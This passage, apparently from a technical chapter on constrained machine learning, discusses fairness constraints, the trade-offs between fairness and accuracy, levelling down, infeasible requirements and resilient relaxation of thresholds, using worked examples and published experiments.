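The large rise in loss on MBPP hardly affected accuracy because it came mostly from lower confidence in answers that were still correct. This would hurt users who rely on the predicted probabilities, but not those who need only the yes-or-no prediction. Without clipping, the loss was below 1.5 on almost every test example, so the network gave the correct answer a probability of at least 22% on those examples. Boero and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary ERM, and just giving the HumanEval examples more weight might have achieved much of the same gain.

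### When the data change after deployment

Every guarantee in this section assumes that new cases come from the same population as the sample. That population can change after deployment, and collecting more data from the old one does not correct for the change. Suppose a language model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts, the maximum allowed. If 1% of prompts are then of a new kind, and the model answers 20% of those harmfully, the overall rate triples to about 0.3%. A held-out test on the old prompts would not reveal the increase.

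Whether a constraint still holds on new data depends on both the constraint and how the data has changed. Suppose a classifier selects 40% of applicants in each of two groups, which satisfies demographic parity. In Group 2, 20% of applicants are qualified, and the classifier selects 80% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified. If the share of qualified applicants in Group 2 rises to 40%, the same classifier selects 50% of that group, 10 percentage points more than in Group 1. A classifier that satisfied equalised odds would still do so, as long as the features of qualified and unqualified applicants in each group were distributed as before. If applicants started to present their qualifications differently, either constraint could be violated.

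The model can also cause the change, as in the simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, where errors drove users away.

If developers can anticipate how the data will change, they can write the constraint to cover that change. Chamon and colleagues did this for images deliberately altered to cause errors. An 18-layer network they trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs classified 85.4% of ordinary test images correctly, but fewer than 15% when an attacker altered each pixel by at most 1% of its range. They then minimised the loss on ordinary images subject to a limit on the loss on altered ones. The resulting network was much more robust than the original, and more accurate on ordinary images than a network trained only on altered ones. It was also robust to a stronger attack of the same type as the one used in training. Training took two to five times as many passes through the data as training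 on altered images alone.

This evidence comes from a simulated change. None of the experiments in this section followed a constrained model after its release, so they don't show how quickly constraints begin to fail in use. A developer can find out only by measuring the constraint again on recent cases, and each measurement needs the sample sizes given at the start of the section. With 200 labelled cases a month, a monthly check can miss a rise of several points in the constrained quantity. For a model that predicts reoffending, the labels may take years to arrive.

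## What a requirement costs the main objective

### The trade-off curve

The trade-off curve, whose steepness is the multiplier, gives the best attainable loss at each threshold:

P(c) = the lowest L(θ) of any model with g(θ) ≤ c

Every model that meets a strict threshold also meets a looser one. Tightening the threshold can therefore only remove candidates, so the best attainable loss either stays the same or rises. Limits on density and on harmful answers produce the same kind of curve, with perplexity and lost reward, respectively, in place of error.

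Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, study this curve for limits on the gap between two groups. The curve is flat until the limit becomes stricter than the best unconstrained classifier's gap, and then it rises. If the classifier may randomise, the curve is convex, so each further one-point reduction in the gap raises it by at least as much as the one before. They do not prove convexity for limits on a ratio, such as the four-fifths rule.

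The points above concern the best possible loss on a fixed dataset. A constraint can still improve results on new data if it steers training away from patterns that don't generalise. In *Resilient Constrained Learning*, Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) trained networks on handwritten digits that they had randomly rotated, shifted or rescaled, and required a low loss on further altered copies of each image. The constraints raised test accuracy from 96.3% to 96.9% on one set of rotated digits but lowered it from 94.6% to 93.7% on shifted digits.

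### The cost when the true probabilities are known

Some of the performance lost to a requirement comes from the problem itself, so even a perfect training method could not recover it. To isolate this part, suppose an employer knows each applicant's exact chance of being qualified.

| Chance of being qualified | Applicants in Group 1 | Applicants in Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 10 |
| 70% | 15 | 10 |
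| 40% | 20 | 15 |
| 20% | 0 | 15 |
| 10% | 30 | 50 |

The employer makes the fewest errors by selecting everyone with a chance of at least 50%. This rule selects 50 people from Group 1 and 20 from Group 2, with 37 expected errors among the 200 applicants, or 18.5%.

If we now require demographic parity, we must close the gap between the two groups' selection rates. Selecting someone with a 40% chance adds 0.2 expected errors, because the decision is wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%. Rejecting someone with a 70% chance adds 0.4, and selecting someone with a 20% chance adds 0.6. Closing the gap with the fewest added errors therefore means selecting the fifteen people in Group 2 with a 40% chance, which adds 3 expected errors, and then rejecting the fifteen in Group 1 with a 70% chance, which adds 6. Both groups now have a selection rate of 35%, and the error rate is 23%.

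Reaching parity lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. Closing the first 15 points of the gap lowered it by 1.5 points and closing the last 15 lowered it by 3, so accuracy fell faster as the gap narrowed, as the theory predicts.

The solution uses a different cut-off for each group, between 70% and 90% for Group 1 and between 20% and 40% for Group 2. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove that the best classifier under demographic parity always has this form, provided the probabilities are spread smoothly. Whatever share of a group the classifier selects, it should take the people with the highest probabilities, because replacing a selected person with a rejected one who has a higher probability would reduce the errors. The same result holds for equal false-positive rates, though the proof is longer. Without a fairness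 constraint, the best rule is a single cut-off for everyone, which is itself a common idea of equal treatment.

If the classifier may not use the group as an input, the cut-off has to vary from person to person. Let p(x) be the chance that an applicant with features x is qualified, and q(x) the chance that such an applicant belongs to Group 1. When both kinds of mistake count equally, Menon and Williamson's rule for demographic parity becomes

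select if p(x) > 0.5 + λ (q(x) − 0.5)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. If the group is known, q is 1 or 0, and λ = 0.5 gives cut-offs of 75% and 25%, which produce exactly the selections above. If it isn't, an applicant whose features suggest an 80% chance of belonging to Group 1 faces a cut-off of 65%, even if she actually belongs to Group 2. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends such rules to several characteristics at once.

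A developer with accurate estimates of the probabilities p and q can reach any point on the curve by changing λ, without retraining. In that case, adjusting a finished classifier does as well as constraining its training.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much fairness constraints worsen the main objective in bail decisions, using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a model of the risk of violent reoffending within two years and simulated detaining 30% of defendants. Applying a single risk cut-off to everyone meant detaining 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. The table compares this rule with the best rules under three fairness constraints. "Low-risk" detainees are people whom the single cut-off rule would have released.

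| What the rule equalises between races | Low-risk share of detainees | Rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Detention rates among people who would not reoffend | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

These harms fall on the victims of the additional crimes and on the low-risk defendants in jail. But the estimates use a model's predictions instead of the true probabilities, and arrests instead of crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones, the estimates are too high for both the difference in risk between the groups and the harm from requiring parity.

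### The census benchmark

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, and the cost also depends on how well training works. The Oklahoma census experiment of Kliachkin and colleagues, which limits the gap in average loss between white and non-white people, shows how much the method matters. The data cover 17,917 people, and the researchers ran every method ten times. They used four solvers for the constrained problem:

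- Stochastic Ghost replaces the loss and the constraints with linear approximations at each step and computes the best small move, loosening the constraints if no move would meet them.
- ALM takes single gradient steps on the augmented Lagrangian.
- SSL-ALM, the smoothed method from the section on fairness criteria, does the same but adds a term that keeps the parameters close to a moving average of their earlier values.
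- Switching Subgradient takes a step to reduce the constrained quantity whenever its estimated excess is above a small tolerance, and a step to reduce the loss otherwise.

The two baselines were plain training and training with a fixed penalty on accuracy differences between the groups. The table shows results on new data. The parity measure is the average distance of the groups' positive rates from their mean, which for two groups is half the gap between them. The equalised-odds measure is the average of the same distance calculated separately for the true-positive and false-positive rates.

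| Method | Error | Parity measure | Equalised-odds measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 20.9% | 0.098 | 0.155 |
| Fixed penalty | 21.1% | 0.091 | 0.141 |
| Switching Subgradient | 21.2% | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| SSL-ALM | 22.3% | 0.083 | 0.108 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 0.086 | 0.123 |
| ALM | 24.4% | 0.058 | 0.114 |

SSL-ALM had an error rate 1.4 percentage points higher than plain training, but this difference is uncertain because both error rates had standard deviations of more than one point across the ten runs. ALM cut the parity measure by 41% but had the highest error.

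Switching Subgradient met the limit on the loss gap better than any other method, yet its fairness measures were slightly worse than those of plain training. Kliachkin and colleagues suggest that their settings led it to prioritise reducing the loss over meeting the constraint, but that is hard to reconcile with how well it met the constraint. A simpler explanation is that the loss depends on how confident the predictions are, so training can equalise the groups' average losses without changing many decisions.

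In a second test, on data from Virginia, the constraints covered five groups defined by marital status. Without constraints, the trained model broke the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. Three constrained solvers met the limits with a loss comparable to that of training with a fixed penalty, which needed preliminary runs to tune its weight. On new data, the penalised model eventually broke the limit for divorced people.

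### Is there really a trade-off?

Published estimates of the accuracy lost to fairness constraints range from zero to more than 15 percentage points. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports losses near both extremes on one benchmark, FairGround. Its method, which adjusts classifiers after training, reduced the gap in positive rates by 96% to 97% for each of three types of model. Gradient-boosted trees lost 15.9 points of accuracy and logistic regression lost 14.8, but a random forest lost only 1.0. On the COMPAS and census data, the loss was at most 3.5 points, and in one case accuracy rose slightly. Part of the measured loss comes from a change in what the adjusted classifier optimises, so the larger figures overstate the loss due to fairness alone.

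Modest improvements in fairness can come with very little loss of accuracy. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026), a fairness penalty reduced the parity gap on COMPAS from 17.1 to 13.2 points, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

The best-known evidence for a negligible cost comes from public services. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that can help only a limited number of cases:

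- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of going to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- advice for 1,000 school projects that might fail to attract donations

In each case Rodolfa and colleagues ranked everyone by risk, measured precision among the chosen cases and compared recall (the true-positive rate) between groups. Without correction, recall was between 50% and 250% higher for the favoured group. They then used earlier data to set a separate cut-off for each group that would equalise recall. On later data the disparities shrank substantially, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every programme.

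The worked example suggests why. The requirement reduced the main objective sharply there because the employer had to reject people with a 70% chance to equalise the rates. Suppose instead that a programme moves 50 of its 500 places from people with a 52% chance of needing help to people with a 50% chance. It reaches one fewer person in need, and precision falls by 0.2 points. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that precision falls little when a programme serves only the highest-risk people, because real cases are common on both sides of the cut-off. In El Salvador the programme could reach about 3% of students, whereas the Broward County simulation detained 30% of defendants. They also expect precision to fall more where the data predict the outcome much less well for one group. They did not establish either explanation, and in the Kansas data precision hardly changed at any list length they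 tried.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) argue in *Unlocking Fairness* that the loss of accuracy may only be apparent, because the labels are biased. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in a group are qualified, but past managers recorded only 20 of those 50 as qualified. Measured against the managers' records, a classifier that selects the 50 qualified applicants has an error of 30%. One that copies the managers has an error of zero, although it is wrong about 30 people. If a fairness constraint moves a classifier from copying the managers towards selecting the qualified applicants, its measured accuracy falls even though its true accuracy rises.

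Real data sets don't include unbiased labels, so Wick and colleagues simulated true labels that did not depend on the protected characteristic, then corrupted some of them to the disadvantage of one group. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels but more accurate when measured against the true ones.

This result depends on the assumption that the groups really are alike, and Wick and colleagues accept that enforcing parity could reduce accuracy where they are not. In comments that NeurIPS published with the paper, a reviewer objected that all the experiments used synthetic data. *How to Be Fair?* explains the result mathematically, but it also describes situations in which minimising a fairness measure does not produce the fairest distribution. A constraint can only undo a bias that it matches. In the example with 50 qualified applicants, selecting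 30 unqualified people alongside the recorded 20 would satisfy parity just as well.

*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) defends the older view, arguing that the tension is a general property of minimising average loss over groups that differ, in numerical prediction and generative models as well as classification. This is compatible with the simulations of Wick and colleagues, in which the groups did not differ in their true labels. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which assumption fits a given data set, which usually can't be determined from the data set alone.

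Developers can also do more than choose a point on a fixed trade-off curve. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, points out that a trade-off is inevitable if the most accurate model has unequal errors and nothing can improve its accuracy for the worst-off group. But developers can often improve that group's accuracy. Other researchers have improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had.

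### Levelling down

In the worked example, the employer reached parity partly by rejecting fifteen members of Group 1 who each had a 70% chance of being qualified. If the number of interviews is not fixed, these rejections only make the two rates equal and help nobody in Group 2.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down, a term from a debate in philosophy about whether equality is worth having when it benefits no one. They argue that it follows from measuring fairness only as a gap between groups. The gap closes whether the better-off group loses or the worse-off group gains, and training leads to whichever mixture reduces accuracy least. In cancer screening, this could mean missing more tumours in one group to match the rate in another. They consider such harm arbitrary and argue that it undermines solidarity between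 groups without improving the position of disadvantaged people, which they take to be the purpose of fair machine learning.

A constraint can even make every group worse off. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of diabetes risk calculators that ignore race. They underestimate the risk for Asian, Hispanic and Black patients and overestimate it for white patients, so patients in every group get poorer treatment.

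Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a floor for each group instead of limiting the gap between groups. The first section's requirement that a minority's error rate be at most 24% had this form. The table compares floors with parity for the employer.

| Requirement | Group 1 selected | Group 2 selected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 18.5% |
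| At least 35% of each group | 50% | 35% | 20.0% |
| Equal rates | 35% | 35% | 23.0% |
| At least 50% of each group | 50% | 50% | 24.5% |

A floor of 35% helps Group 2 as much as parity does, with fewer errors and no loss to Group 1, but it leaves a gap of 15 points between the groups. A floor of 50% closes the gap without levelling down, but its error is 1.5 points higher than parity's. Training under a parity constraint levels down because that avoids the extra error.

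Floors do not remove every conflict. If the employer can interview only 70 people, giving a place to someone in Group 2 means taking one from someone in Group 1. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that do nothing for the disadvantaged group, so their objection does not cover this case. A floor on selection rates also helps a group only if being selected is a benefit, which it is not when people are selected for detention. Someone also has to choose the level of the floor, and may set it higher than any useful model can reach.

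### Requirements that no model can meet

A requirement can be mathematically impossible to meet. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three fairness conditions can hold together, even approximately, only when the data is close to a few special cases. More often, the requirement is too strict for the model and the data, and developers can rarely tell this in advance. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) limits the error at each future time step and notes that there may be no choice of parameters that meets every limit.

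Multipliers that keep growing during training can be a sign that the constraints conflict. In the earlier example with loss (w − 3)², no w can satisfy both w ≤ 1 and w ≥ 2. The two excesses, w − 1 and 2 − w, always add up to 1, so with a dual step of 0.5 the sum of the two multipliers rises by at least 0.5 every round. The parameter w settles at 1.5, where both constraints are violated equally, while the multipliers keep growing. When w ≤ 1 was the only constraint, its multiplier stopped at 4.

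A requirement that is only just feasible can also produce a very large multiplier. If the constraint is w² ≤ c, the final multiplier is 3/√c − 1, which is 2 at c = 1, 29 at c = 0.01 and 299 at c = 0.0001. Below c = 0 there is no solution. Unlike the multiplier for an infeasible requirement, these multipliers eventually level off, but this may take so long that a developer can't tell the two cases apart. A multiplier also grows without limit when the constraint's gradient is zero, as with the switched-off unit. One way to check whether the requirements are feasible is to train on the constraints alone and see whether any model meets them.

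An extreme requirement may be feasible but leave the model useless. In *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025), about 46% of the examples had a positive label. When the constraint fixed each group's rate of positive predictions at 50%, training converged in about 400 passes through the data. At 90%, training ran more than ten times as long without reaching the stopping condition, and the resulting classifier made the same prediction for everyone.

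### Relaxing the thresholds

A developer whose requirements prove too strict can loosen them by hand and train again. Hounie and colleagues automate this with resilient constrained learning. Each threshold cᵢ becomes cᵢ + uᵢ, where the relaxation uᵢ is at least zero, and the developer chooses a function h(u) for the cost of relaxing. Training then solves

minimise L(θ) + h(u) subject to gᵢ(θ) ≤ cᵢ + uᵢ, for every constraint i

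At the solution, relaxing a constraint slightly further would raise the penalty on relaxation by as much as it lowers the best achievable loss. The multiplier is the rate at which that loss falls, so constraints with large multipliers get the most relaxation. With a quadratic penalty (β/2)u² on a relaxation u, the solution is exactly u = λ/β, where λ is the multiplier. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) uses this rule for constraints on how much each layer of a network must improve on the last.

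For the single constraint w ≤ 1 with β = 6, the solution is w = 1.5, with a relaxation of u = 0.5 and a multiplier of 3. For the incompatible constraints w ≤ 1 and w ≥ 2, with β = 6 for both, w converges to about 1.71. The relaxations are about 0.71 and 0.29, and the multipliers stop growing at about 4.3 and 1.7. The constraint w ≤ 1 is relaxed more because the loss pulls w towards 3.

The algorithm adds one line to gradient descent-ascent:

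uᵢ ← max(0, uᵢ − ηᵤ (slope of h in uᵢ − λᵢ))

and the multiplier update uses the excess over the relaxed threshold. The underlying problem is not as new as it looks. The best choice of uᵢ is always the size of the violation, so the objective is the same as the loss plus a penalty h on violations. With a quadratic h, this is the squared penalty from the section on fixed penalties. The developer still has to choose β, but gets to see how far each threshold has moved and how much pressure remains on it. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to agents that learn by trial and error.

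In the experiment with altered digits, relaxing the constraints avoided the loss of accuracy that strict constraints had caused. On shifted digits, accuracy was 95.2% with relaxed constraints, 93.7% with strict constraints and 94.6% with unconstrained training. Relaxation was smallest when the constraints matched the alterations actually present in the data.

Hounie and colleagues also tested federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. The original constraints kept each client's loss close to the average. The researchers ranked the clients by accuracy with and without relaxation, then compared clients of the same rank. On CIFAR-10 images, relaxation improved accuracy at 77% to 79% of the ranks, by at most 2.1 points, but the largest drop was 10 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it improved accuracy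 at 92% or more of the ranks, by at most 4.8 points, but the largest drop was 23.3 points.

The clients with the most images from rare classes got the largest relaxations, though the original constraints did most to protect these clients. A developer who relaxes a fairness limit this way weakens the protection most for the groups that are hardest for the model to serve. If the limit comes from a law or a public commitment, the relaxed model breaks it by the size of the relaxation.
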